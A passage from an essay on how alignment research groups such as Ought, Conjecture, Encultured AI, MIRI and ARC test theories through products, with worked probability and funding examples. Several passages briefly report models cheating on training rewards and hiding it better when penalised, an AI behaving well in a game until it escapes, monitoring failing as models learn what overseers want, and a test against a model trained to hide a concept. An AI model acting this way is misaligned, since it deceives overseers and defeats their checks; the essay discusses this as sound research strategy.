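Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies participants tried suited only this game and these album reviews. The number of questions also grew out of control. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over two months without answering the original question. Ought concluded that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

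So Ought simplified the task. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and make claims about them that were clearly true or clearly false. For each claim, an expert wrote a short argument made of smaller claims and quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations that might undermine the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to be sound. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges' combined estimates were high enough at every step.

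Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw a claim with no argument guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, so the judges weren't relying on what they already knew. With the full arguments and the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Ought chose the settings, such as how confident judges had to be, after seeing the results. When it did the same for judges who saw no argument, their accuracy was 55%, so the arguments improved the result by only about seven claims. Two other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55% with the full arguments. Ought reported all this itself and called the method brittle.

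Part of the problem is that one wrong judgement can cause a good argument to be rejected. If judges correctly accept each sound step 85% of the time, independently, a true claim supported by four steps will pass only 52% of the time. With 20 steps, it will pass 4% of the time. Ought wanted to move on to much longer arguments, which would require judges to be far more accurate at each step.

### The method or the task

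Ought examined each error. In one argument, an expert falsely claimed that a film was about high-school activists and supported this with quotations from a review that called them "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, but no short quotation showed this, and the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. In other arguments, judges didn't notice that a crucial piece of evidence was missing, and Ought thought many of the steps were too complicated. Some of the supposedly clear claims had been ambiguous from the start.

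Better instructions could fix some of these errors, and letting the expert write rebuttals in their own words could fix others. But when a critic spends two paragraphs implying that a film is good without saying so, a few short quotations may not show that. Ought saw this as a limit of short arguments, though it expected longer ones to help.

Ought's staff later said that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right way to split it up. They could have used essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they didn't know whether the method didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better.

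Suppose Ought had given its method a 50% chance of working. If half of all tasks are so unsuitable that even a good method fails on them, a failed experiment should lower that chance only to 33%. If only one task in ten is unsuitable, a failure should lower the chance to 9%. Ought could therefore learn much more from each failure by improving its choice of tasks.

### Elicit

Ought then tried forecasting and eventually built Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds academic papers, answers questions about them and summarises their findings. Ought meant Elicit to put factored cognition into practice, with language models doing many of the small steps. It wanted people to supervise the steps a system takes to reach an answer, instead of training the system only to produce answers that score well.

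Ought no longer had to invent tasks, because Elicit's users brought their own. A researcher reviewing the evidence for a treatment might want to know whether a trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor the people treating them knew who got the treatment. Elicit could answer with a confidence level and point to the relevant passages. A failure on such a question mattered to somebody, which was hard to say of a failure on an album review. Ought's staff said that researchers spent much of their time on questions about the strength of evidence.

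The staff also argued that alignment research would eventually have to cross the *theory-practice gap* between a correct theory and a method that works on real systems. Researchers can finish the theory first, then design algorithms and apply them, or they can develop all three together and let problems in one change the others. Ought saw merit in both approaches but thought some groups should take the second, especially if powerful AI might come soon.

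*Ought's theory of change* describes a plan for Elicit to grow from literature reviews into a general assistant for evidence, arguments, plans and decisions. If Elicit succeeded, other companies might copy its approach because it worked better, whether or not they cared about safety.

Ought's staff acknowledged tensions between doing research and building a product. An impressive research demonstration might be useless to customers, and Ought might learn nothing about alignment from building the features customers wanted. Language models were barely good enough to replace the people in the earlier experiments, which limited what Ought could learn from the models. Sometimes the best way to improve the product might be to use a bigger model. The staff also worried about splitting tasks into steps when users didn't need it.

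Ought's staff thought the benefits outweighed these problems for them because their research and product suited each other unusually well. Ought studied reasoning steps that people endorse, so it needed people who cared about good reasoning and had hard questions to answer. The staff doubted they would have built a product if they had been working on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. That problem is closer to Wentworth's and the invented group's, so theorists should hesitate to cite Elicit as a model for their own work.

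### What became of the company and the hypothesis

In 2022 Ought's staff also expected that balancing research and product would be harder if they worked for a profit-making company, and about a year later most of them were working for one. Ought (2023) sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company that can make a profit but also has a stated public purpose. An independent board decided to do this so that Elicit could raise money and grow. Ought kept a stake in the company. It expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume its activities if Elicit made a profit for its investors.

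In September 2023, Elicit announced $9 million in funding and more than 200,000 users a month. An online company profile titled *Elicit*, last updated in April 2026, lists $33 million in total funding and more than two million researchers using the product. The profile is a weak source, and its two million may not be a monthly figure, but many researchers almost certainly want such a tool.

Ought has published much less about the hypothesis since then. In January 2026, the spin-off was still the newest entry on Ought's *Updates* page, and none of the earlier entries contains a final verdict on factored cognition. When asked in 2022 who else was studying factored cognition, Andreas Stuhlmüller, who went on to run Elicit, named one researcher at New York University and another at OpenAI in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*. Researchers who tested debate with judges who could not read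 the story being debated were also studying how a weak judge can check a stronger adviser.

AI companies have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, largely by rewarding correct final answers. The results support Ought's idea that working in steps helps a model, but Ought's proposal also required that a person could check each step.

Elicit's growth is therefore hard to count for or against the hypothesis. Language models improved greatly between 2022 and 2026, and a tool for searching papers would have benefited even if splitting questions into steps had added nothing. A user who gets a good summary has no reason to care how Elicit produced it. To test whether splitting helped, someone would have to give the same model the same questions with and without splitting them into steps, and compare how often people caught the mistakes.

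### Teaching founders to test hypotheses

Start-up founders get feedback from customers all the time, so they are a good group for studying whether it helps to have a theory first. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2016 experiment in which 116 Italian start-ups received ten training sessions. The researchers randomly assigned some founders to learn how to predict the performance of their idea and test those predictions rigorously. The others learned the same techniques for getting feedback but could use them however they liked.

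*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three later ones in Milan, Turin and London, for a total of 759 firms. Both groups learned to run interviews, surveys and experiments, but only the treated founders had to explain why their business should work, derive hypotheses from that explanation and design tests for them.

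A founder in London who sold consumer electronics believed that his customers knew little about technology and only wanted to solve a particular problem. If he was right, he would sell more by advertising solutions than products. He advertised some memory cards as the solution for specific devices and others in the usual way, and the first kind sold much better.

| Trial | Firms | Effect of the training on the chance of abandoning the idea |
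|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 percentage points |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 |
| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 |

About a third of all the firms abandoned their idea during the study, so an increase of almost ten percentage points is large. The overall effect is unlikely to be due to chance, although the first trial was too small to show much on its own. Treated founders gave up nearly three weeks earlier on average.

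The trials differ on how the training affects changes to a founder's idea. In the first, founders who received the training made more radical changes to what they sold or whom they sold it to. The later trials did not find this. In an earlier draft of the 2024 study, the researchers reported that the training led to fewer changes. In the published version, the training had no clear effect on the average number of changes, but it made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to change direction exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice. The researchers interpret this as a more focused search. They may be right, but they developed the explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

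Treated firms also earned about €7,000 more on average. Many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few successes could strongly affect that difference.

Camuffo and colleagues treat abandoning an idea as a good outcome because it frees founders to do something better. Both groups knew how to gather feedback, but the founders who also learned to write down and test hypotheses gave up more often. Nobody can observe how the abandoned businesses would have done, so some founders may have given up too soon. Still, this result is encouraging for anyone who worries about unfalsifiable optimism. Theorists may respond less to such training, because a founder can test an advertisement in a week and has to pay the bills in the meantime.

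### Conditions for an informative product

The invented group should first check whether the theorem is what makes its tool work. The insurance company might renew because the tool has a convenient display or because the group's engineers adjust every detector by hand. To find out, the group can remove the theorem's calculation, leave everything else the same, and see whether the detectors get worse.

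It also needs to compare the tool with the obvious simpler method, which is to run both models on the same claims and match the internal features that correlate most strongly. The group should also compare the tool with whatever the customer would otherwise use. If another AI model can now label thousands of claims cheaply, carrying the old detector over may no longer be worth much, even if the theorem is right.

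Suppose ten companies each test the tool against correlation on their own data, without knowing which method is which. The group predicts in advance that its tool will win at eight or more. If the theorem adds nothing, the tool has an even chance of winning at each company, and about a 5% chance of winning at eight or more. If the assumptions hold and the tool wins four times in five, that 5% becomes 68%. A successful prediction should then raise the group's confidence in its assumptions from 30% to 84%. A failed one should lower it to 13%, whereas poor sales would have lowered it only to 27%.

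Finally, the group must be able to trace a failure to its cause, which Ought could seldom do in its early experiments. One way is to have an engineer build a new detector from fresh labels for a few customers, to show what a good detector could achieve. The group should also measure directly whether the theorem's assumptions hold in each pair of models.

| What the group finds | Probable cause |
|---|---|
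| Even the detector built from fresh labels fails | The new model may lack the concept, so the task was unsuitable |
| Fresh labels work, the tool fails, and the assumptions don't hold | The theory doesn't fit these networks |
| Fresh labels work, the tool fails, and the assumptions do hold | A bug in the program or a mistake in the proof |
| The tool works on small models but is too slow on the customer's | Computation |
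| The tool works no better than correlation | The theory adds nothing to this product |
| The tool beats correlation, but customers cancel | Price, convenience or lack of demand |

Only some of these findings should make the group doubt its theory. If customers cancel a tool that clearly beats correlation, the group has a business problem, but it also has good evidence that its assumptions hold in at least some trained networks. A tool that only matches correlation gives the group no new reason to believe the theory, even if customers are delighted with it.

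## When a product test teaches little or misleads

Wentworth and Lorell built a product, starting in late 2023. Wentworth thought the biggest weakness of his earlier mathematics was that it worked poorly with approximations. Natural latents had just fixed this, so he thought the theory was ready to try on users.

### The image editor

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures. It has to represent what a picture contains somewhere in its internal activity, and other people had already built tools that edit pictures by altering that activity. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to find the natural latents inside a standard generator and let users edit those. They hoped natural latents would match human concepts better than the variables in earlier tools did, so that a user could change one recognisable thing, such as the position of a head, and the rest of the picture would adjust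 naturally.

They knew that even a correct theory usually needs many rounds of trial and insight before it works in practice. They tried to skip most of this by choosing the easiest and crudest method at each step. They thought it probably wouldn't work, but hoped to learn something useful anyway.

The project took three to four months. The editor did not work very well, and Wentworth reported at the end of 2024 that he and Lorell had got little useful feedback from it. By then they considered the project a major mistake.

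### Why a hasty failure is uninformative

Suppose the invented group rushes out a crude version of its tool. The tool has a 10% chance of working if the theory is right about trained networks and a 2% chance if it is wrong. Success would raise the group's confidence in the theory from 30% to 68%. But the tool will fail about 96% of the time, and failure should lower that confidence only to 28%, because a crude tool is likely to fail even if the theory is right. If each crude tool took three to four months to build, the group would need 16 independent failures, over four to five years, to lower its confidence to 10%.

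The shortcuts make success unlikely, even though none of them looks reckless when the group chooses it. If the tool relies on five shortcuts and each has a 63% chance of being good enough, all five will be good enough only about 10% of the time. When the tool fails, the group can't tell whether the theory or one of the shortcuts was wrong.

A slower product would tell the group more, even if it used up the whole year.

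| Plan | Chance of success if the theory is right | Chance of success if it is wrong | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hasty product | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |
| Three hasty products, counting any success | 27% | 6% | 66% | 25% |
| One careful product | 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |

The middle row makes the hasty approach look better than it is, because it treats the three attempts as independent when the group would probably reuse most of its shortcuts. A hasty attempt can still make sense if it takes only a week, since a 4% chance of such a large jump in confidence has some value. But Wentworth and Lorell spent a third of a year on theirs.

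Readers of Wentworth's report raised possibilities that the project could neither confirm nor rule out. One suggested trying the ideas on a much larger image generator, because the internals of bigger networks are sometimes less muddled. Another guessed, with low confidence, that bigger networks are harder to understand.

Several readers questioned the choice of images. A picture is a grid of coloured dots showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle, whereas text has already sorted the world into concepts. Wentworth wanted to start with pixels because he is trying to understand this sorting. A researcher who finds a link between the words "human" and "dog" in a language model must still work out what it implies about actual humans and dogs. That is a good reason to study images, but a theorist whose product fails can then also blame the images.

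### Fluids, and a return to theory

After a few months of smaller theoretical projects, Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, with another product in mind. A computer can't follow every small swirl in a large body of air or water, so people choose quantities that summarise the small-scale motion and program the different levels of detail by hand. Ideally, a simulator that used natural latents would find the right summaries itself. Wentworth thought such a simulator could make today's fluid simulators obsolete.

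A simulator would be easier to judge than an image editor, because anyone could compare its accuracy and use of computing power with those of existing programs. But by the end of 2024 the work had produced nothing notable. Wentworth and Lorell had moved on to another project with an image generator, and Wentworth was still not really getting the feedback from practice that he was counting on.

The 2025 update of *The Plan* names no product. It describes two ways to study natural abstraction. One is to check the theory on physical systems, and the other is to train several networks on images or video and look inside for what they all represent. Wentworth had spent most of the previous few years on physical systems and considered the network approach much less developed.

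The gap that keeps the theory from yielding a gas law would also have caused trouble for the simulator, which has to calculate how large-scale quantities affect one another. The simulator could therefore have failed even if all of Wentworth and Lorell's theorems about natural latents applied perfectly to fluids.

A commenter on the update thought the theory lumped together particular objects and general categories, such as one tree and the concept of a tree. This matters for the image editor because moving one person's head requires finding that particular head, and a theory that is good at categories might not help. Before building anything, a group can list everything the product needs from the theory and mark what the theory already provides. If something important is missing and the product fails, the group will learn little about the rest of the theory.

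### What customers reward

A product test can also give clear feedback about something other than the theory. Suppose the insurance company would miss 20% fewer staged claims if the group's tool ran on a larger model, and 3% fewer if the group refined its theorem. The company will reasonably ask for the larger model. After two years of such requests, the group may have a profitable business and nobody working on the theorem.

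Ought's staff worried about a pull of this kind at Elicit. Two other alignment start-ups handled it differently.

### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021 to sell products and do alignment research. In adamShimi's *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked Leahy, the chief executive, why the company wanted products at all. He said that donors seemed to have plenty of money for safety work, that products take a lot of effort to build and maintain, and that profitable ones tend to speed up competition in AI.

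Leahy answered that venture capitalists had offered more money with fewer conditions than charitable funders had. He expected product work to compete very little with alignment work, because separate teams would build software on top of Conjecture's own language models. He said Conjecture would change its strategy if charitable funders offered $200 million a year for alignment research. He did not yet know what the products would be. He said researchers would follow the directions they found most promising, and he expected good research to produce useful spin-offs without planning for them.

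Keeping a company's products separate from its research should protect the research from customers' demands, but it also means that customers can't test the research. In early 2023 Conjecture released Verbalize, a program that turns speech into text. A customer can easily tell whether a transcript is accurate, but its accuracy isn't evidence for or against Conjecture's ideas about the insides of neural networks, which had been one of its main research subjects until then.

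Conjecture's research changed direction at about the same time. In February 2023, it announced that its main safety proposal was now "cognitive emulation", which aimed to build systems whose limits people can predict. It thought this would be much simpler than aligning a general AI directly. Critics wrote that year that many of its researchers who studied the inner workings of neural networks had left after the change. They also estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. They expected investors with little interest in safety to push the company towards profit, and thought it might eventually build larger language models to improve its products.

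Conjecture called the criticism a hit piece that ignored its current direction, though it agreed its research output had been weak. One defender thought early results were an unfair way to judge a group that makes long-shot bets. Another reader asked how funders should then decide which of these groups deserved money.

Conjecture may have changed its research for reasons other than pressure from investors or customers. It had published a list of its own research mistakes, and disappointing results are a good reason to try something else. But sales of a transcription program could not have given the company evidence against its old agenda or for its new one.

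### Encultured AI

Andrew Critch and Nick Hay tried harder to make customers' wishes match their own research goals. In August 2022 their company, Encultured AI, described a planned platform where researchers could run safety experiments with real users, such as testing whether an AI system respects people's physical boundaries or can learn a culture the way a newcomer does.

Encultured AI's experiments needed many human participants. The founders first thought of paying them, then decided to offer a service people would want anyway. They compared six kinds of service by asking whether the company could safely grow by following the market, whether users would generate good data, whether progress would avoid alarming rival countries, and whether researchers could test how an AI helps someone with a body. Video games met all four criteria. Healthcare fell short only on data, because of privacy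 rules, and education did badly on growth because parents and governments pay for it but young people use it.

Encultured AI therefore decided to make a game. Players pay for what they find fun, so the company expected the market to push it towards its research goals. If an experimental AI entered the game and spoiled it for everyone, that would be a good reason not to let the AI act on its own in the real world.

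Readers saw several ways the test could mislead. Game companies have a reason to make their games addictive, and an addictive game may not be good for its players. An AI smart enough to be dangerous might realise that it is in a game and behave well until it gets out. With thousands of strangers playing, it would be hard to hide the game from the AI. Another reader doubted that good behaviour in a game had anything to do with alignment methods that would still work on much more capable systems.

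Others doubted that the company would ever make a game. One reader, who had tried and failed to make games for years, gave an 80% chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and give up within a year. Another gave a 90% chance that the whole company would fail, "but potentially usefully fail".

Two years later a reader noticed that Encultured had moved to healthcare and asked for a post-mortem of the game. Critch's account, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), mentions the game work only briefly. By then he was most worried about a slower danger, in which machines take over the economy until it no longer needs people. He wanted to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, and chose healthcare partly because AI developers in that field have to work out what it means to care for someone while respecting their autonomy.

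Critch told a reader that, under the new service, a patient can hire the company to collect her medical records, research a question about her health and prepare her for a doctor's appointment. The company does not train AI on sensitive patient data, which protects patients but gives up much of the data about people that was a reason for wanting users in 2022. According to Encultured's *Client waitlist form for patients & clinicians interested in AI-assisted healthcare*, the company was testing several names in advertisements, including HealthcareAgents and CureWith. The responses would show which name attracts patients, which is useful to know but has no bearing on alignment.

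Critch's customers may still give him relevant feedback, because his goal has changed. If he wants industries that care for people to thrive, a patient who pays and gets better help achieves a small part of that goal. But she provides almost no evidence about the original question of how an experimental AI behaves among people. Someone who reads only the company's sales figures could easily miss this difference.

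### Aligning products and aligning superintelligence

A company can also keep its research goal but collect evidence about the wrong systems. The essay *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* separates two problems that often share a name. One is making today's AI products do roughly what users ask. The other is understanding how to build minds that would stay safe if they became far more capable than people. The product problem is easier for companies to hire for, more profitable and quicker to show results, and funders can judge progress on it more easily. The essay accepts that product work may help with the harder problem, but says that any plan must eventually solve it.

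It mainly argues that ordinary experiments depend on conditions that a superhuman AI could break. Researchers rely on being able to try again after a failure. They also rely on the thing they are studying not to be aware of them, fake the data or try to persuade them of something.

Current AI systems already cast doubt on the assumption about fake data. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that companies' training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A customer would notice less cheating whether a model had become honest or harder to catch, so customer satisfaction is weak evidence of honesty. Christiano leads a research group that works on theory as a backup in case today's methods fail completely.

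A commenter on the essay thought its title made a claim without giving a reason. They suggested a more exact distinction between "local" alignment, which holds within a known range of conditions, and "asymptotic" alignment, where there is good reason to expect uncertainty about the system's behaviour to shrink as it does more work.

Suppose each generation of AI helps build the next, and the first handover has a 2% chance of losing an important safety property. If every later handover carries the same risk, the chance of having lost the property reaches about 50% after 35 handovers. If the risk instead halves with each handover, the total never exceeds 4%. A company that tests only the first handover would measure 2% in both cases.

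Some readers thought the essay's standard was too high. One asked for evidence that current methods would fail on stronger systems, since a product that sincerely follows written principles might pass them on to its successors, and each successor might hold them more firmly. Someone replied that companies should have to show that their methods will carry over before they build such systems. Another reader pointed out that an AI needn't resist every misuse if society controls dangerous AI in other ways, as it controls nuclear weapons. Both objections are fair reasons not to treat product work as irrelevant, but a good result on this year's model still doesn't measure the trend across successive models.

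### The case for start-ups anyway

People who favour alignment start-ups accept that customers may reward methods that help with current AI but fail on stronger systems. They still think a method can be worth developing if it improves on existing alignment plans, even if it could never solve the problem alone. They also expect researchers to be able to detect when a method stops working as models grow, and think this evidence would convince more people than a theoretical argument that the method will fail. And an idea that doesn't scale may develop into one that does if somebody keeps working on it.

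These advocates add that investors shape what a company focuses on, so they want investors who can wait for long-term technical bets instead of asking about quarterly profit. Conjecture's critics would presumably agree. The advocates run a consulting business and invite founders to work with them, so they have some stake in the answer, but that doesn't affect whether their argument is sound.

The reply works best for failures that appear gradually and visibly. If a detector misses 5% of staged claims on one model, 8% on the next and 15% on the one after, the group will see the method failing and can warn others. But sales may be higher than ever when a method fails because a model has become capable enough to deceive the people checking it. So the disagreement is mostly about which kind of failure to expect from future methods.

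### Designing the test

To avoid repeating what happened with the image editor, the invented group should work out before it starts how much failure would lower its confidence. If failure would lower it by only two percentage points, the project is a gamble on success and should be funded as one. To learn from failure, the group first has to remove other explanations for it.

One way is to try the shortcuts on a problem with a known answer. Wentworth and Lorell could have trained a small generator on artificial pictures in which a single number sets the position of a head, then checked whether their algorithm found that number. If it didn't, the algorithm or one of its shortcuts would have been at fault, and they would have known before building an editor. They could then have checked whether the variables they found in the full-sized generator met the mediation and redundancy conditions.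 If the variables met both but users found the edits unnatural, that would have been real evidence that natural latents don't match human concepts.

Suppose this sort of rehearsal raises the crude tool's chance of working from 10% to 40% if the theory is right, and from 2% to 4% if it is wrong. Failure would then lower the group's confidence in the theory from 30% to 21%, rather than to 28%.

The group can check whether customers are rewarding the theory or the model by measuring the theorem's contribution separately. Each time the insurance company changes to a larger model, the group runs the tool and the simple correlation method on the same claims and compares the results.

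| Insurance company's model | Claims misjudged using the theorem | Claims misjudged using correlation | Theorem's errors as a share of correlation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 42% | 71% |
| Medium | 18% | 24% | 75% |
| Large | 9% | 10% | 90% |

The company sees errors fall from 30% to 9% and renews its subscription. But the theorem's advantage is disappearing, and the group's hopes depended on the method mattering more as models improved. The group should write down before the first upgrade how large an advantage it expects on the bigger models, because once the business is thriving, it will be hard to admit that the shrinking advantage matters.

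The group also needs to test its tool on a model trained to evade it, and customers won't provide that test. It can pay an outside engineer to train a copy of the company's model to give the same answers as before but hide the relevant concept from the tool. If the tool still finds the concept, the group has learned something about deception that it couldn't have learned from subscriptions, since a tool that fails this test could still sell well. The result applies only to models that today's engineers know how to make deceptive.

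## Deciding whether to continue, redirect or stop

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 1.5% chance that developers will use the invented programme's test. The group needs $2 million to finish, and she thinks a test that developers use would do as much good as $100 million spent on her next-best option. Since 2% of $100 million is $2 million, she should pay only if the chance is above 2%. At 1.5% she should turn the group down, unless she can cheaply find out more first.

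### When a test is worth paying for

In the engineer's check, the group matches features of two trained networks. A success would raise the chance of use to 3.6%, and she would fund the group. A failure would lower it to 0.8%, and she would turn the group down. The check on toy systems would move the chance to about 1.6% after a success or 1.3% after a failure. Both are below her 2% threshold, so she would turn the group down either way and has no reason to pay for the toy check.

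The *value of information* is how much better she can expect to do by deciding after a test than by deciding now. Let $V$ be the benefit of use, $C$ the cost of the programme, $p$ the chance of use now and $p_r$ the chance after result $r$. Then

$$\text{value of the test} = \sum_r P(r)\,\max(0,\;p_rV - C)\;-\;\max(0,\;pV - C).$$

The zeros are there because she can always decline and gain nothing. The engineer's check has a 25% chance of success, after which funding the group would gain her $1.6 million ($3.6 million minus $2 million). After a failure she would decline. The check is worth a quarter of $1.6 million, or $400,000, so she should buy it if it costs $100,000, even though there is a 75% chance that it will only confirm her decision to decline.

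The same check is worth less to a funder whose mind is nearly made up.

| Cost of the programme | Chance of use needed | Decision without the check | After success | After failure | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0.5% | Fund | Fund | Fund | $0 |
| $1 million | 1% | Fund | Fund | Decline | $150,000 |
| $2 million | 2% | Decline | Fund | Decline | $400,000 |
| $3 million | 3% | Decline | Fund | Decline | $150,000 |
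| $4 million | 4% | Decline | Decline | Decline | $0 |

The group may still want to run the toy check. If the calculation fails on a system built to suit it, the code probably has a bug, and it is better to spend an afternoon finding it before the engineer sees the work. But the result does not affect whether the funder should pay for three more years.

A check also has to come early. Suppose the group had to spend half of the $2 million before anyone could run the engineer's check. If the check succeeded, the group would spend the other $1 million on work worth $3.6 million, and if it failed, the project would end. On average the plan would lose $350,000, even though the check is just as informative. Theorists usually want to finish the proof before testing whether its assumptions fit any real system, so the most informative result comes after most of the money is spent.

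### Low chances and large benefits

Paul Christiano returned in 2026 to lead his theory group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary. He estimates that its next few years of work will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that an exceptional opportunity, which is hard to dispute if his estimates are right.

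His argument depends on how other safety methods might fail. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Monitoring an AI and adjusting its training might well fail together, because both get harder as models learn to detect what their overseers want to see. A theory that explains why a network behaves as it does might still work if both failed.

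People often call this a portfolio argument, and it is easy to overstate. Suppose a funder backs fifty programmes like the invented one. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 53% chance that at least one is used. Now suppose all fifty need trained networks to be tidy inside, and there is an even chance that they are. Each programme then has a 3% chance of being used if the networks are tidy and no chance if they aren't, so the chance of at least one success falls to 39%. If the first success matters much more than the second, a programme that relies on different assumptions from the funder's others is therefore worth more to her. But fifty programmes at $2 million each cost $100 million and have an expected benefit of at most $75 million, so backing many of them doesn't make up for the expected loss on each.

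Neglect is another reason to accept a low chance of success. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reasoned that traditional funders were unlikely to support MIRI's research and that few people worked on AI risk full-time, so additional money could do a great deal if the research was better than it looked. This is a fair point about what money can add, but neglect is not evidence that a theory fits real systems, and people sometimes neglect an idea because they have examined it and found nothing of value.

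The same reasoning can also justify funding almost anything. Suppose somebody values preventing human extinction at $100 trillion. A $2 million project would then be worth funding if it had a one in 50 million chance of preventing extinction. Nobody can tell such a chance from zero, so a threshold set this way doesn't rule out any project, even one that most people would find absurd.

A funder can judge a theory programme by comparing it with other projects that aim at the same benefit. If $2 million spent on experiments has a 2% chance of preventing a disaster, a theory programme with the same budget needs a 2% chance too, whether the disaster would cost millions or trillions. She should also expect some proposals to pass her threshold because someone's estimates were too generous.

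### Rules fixed in advance

People find it hard to stop a project they chose themselves, a tendency psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. In 1976 Barry Staw asked business students to act as a manager dividing research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had picked a division earlier in the exercise and then learned that it had done badly gave it an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students whose choice had gone well, or who had inherited someone else's choice, gave about $9 million.

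Money already spent also makes people more likely to continue a project. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company whose rival had just brought out a better plane. When the company had already spent 90% of the $10 million budget for its own plane, 41 of 48 people would spend the last million. When the story left out the earlier spending, only 10 of 60 would. These decisions were imaginary, and finishing a nearly complete project is often sensible, but the plane was equally likely to sell in both versions.

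William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997) looked for ways to reduce managers' commitment to a failing product by having them run a simulated launch that went badly. Better information did little to help. Setting a stopping rule before the launch, or giving the decision to somebody new, worked better.

The invented group and its funder could agree on both. If the group has not passed the engineer's check by the end of March 2028, the funder stops paying for the theorem but pays salaries for six more months so that people can write up what they have and look for other work. Someone who did not approve the original grant decides whether the group met the condition.

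The group will probably ask for another try if it fails, so the rule should cover retries. With up to five independent tries, the group's chance of passing at least once would rise from 60% to 99% if the theorem's assumptions hold, but also from 10% to 41% if they don't. A success would then raise the chance of use to only about 2.5%, compared with 3.6% if the group were allowed a single try. Granting one extension for a stated reason, such as a bug in the engineer's software, does much less damage than routinely granting them.

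Open Philanthropy attached a looser condition to its first grant to MIRI. It thought it was unlikely to renew its support in two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. An enthusiastic review of logical induction arguably supplied that case within a year. But nobody had written down what a stronger case would look like, so when Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2019, with its view little changed, nobody could tell whether MIRI had met the condition. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, nearly nine times the first grant.

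Stopping rules can also make people quit too early. Chip Heath found in 1995 that people who set themselves a budget sometimes quit when they reach it, even if finishing would clearly be worthwhile. A rule based on a result avoids this better than one based on the amount spent.

### MIRI gives up on its new direction

In 2017, MIRI began research meant to replace the foundations of machine learning. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights bit by bit until it performs well, without anyone having to understand the resulting network. MIRI wanted a different way to build powerful systems, designed from the start so that people could understand them and direct them at a goal. Its staff wrote a lot of software to test their intuitions, but they judged progress much as theorists do.

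In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) called the goal of the research "deconfusion", which means being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He acknowledged that, for the time being, others would have to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

In its fundraiser a year later, MIRI (2019) said progress had been slower than expected. Soares said he felt less confused every week, but he was disappointed that the work had taken so much time and had expected exciting results sooner. He still expected some before too long. MIRI had a research team of about 20 and planned to add about ten people by the end of 2021.

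In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced that the project had largely failed. Soares meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the theory was flawed. He argued that because the arrival of advanced AI sets a deadline, a sufficiently slow project is worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed.

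Some of this evidence was available in 2019. A bright person who thinks about a problem for months will usually feel less confused, whether or not the approach will ever work, so the feeling is almost no evidence that it will. The missing results were more informative. If Soares had publicly predicted a specific result in 2018, with a date and a probability, the disappointing year would have counted as a missed checkpoint. MIRI may have kept private forecasts, but outsiders saw it planning to hire more people after a slow year. That looks like escalating commitment, though it would also have been reasonable if the work was short of engineers.

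The right decision depends on which of the three possible causes is the real one. New staff might rescue a good theory that the old staff had applied badly, but not a false one. MIRI let some people try to rescue the theory and moved its leaders to other work, which seems right when finding the cause might take another year. Outsiders couldn't help find the cause because they hadn't seen the research.

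Replying to comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee discussed an ambitious research push, which the employee dated to 2020 and 2021. It had produced essentially nothing, but the employee still considered it "absolutely the right bet". That may be true, since a good bet can lose, but no one can check it without knowing the odds beforehand. The employee also thought that MIRI was well calibrated when it estimated a project's chance of success, but offered no list of those estimates. A commenter's earlier question about how MIRI could tell its successes from its failures is still a good one.

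### From theorems to policy

MIRI made its next, larger change in January 2024, when it announced in a strategy update that policy and public communication were now its main priorities. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It thought that alignment research, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted. Most of its researchers answered a poll in late 2023, and their median forecast for human-level general AI was nine years away.

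One staff member disagreed in a footnote. She thought that in the longer run MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and she wanted technical work that would help regulators set safety standards.

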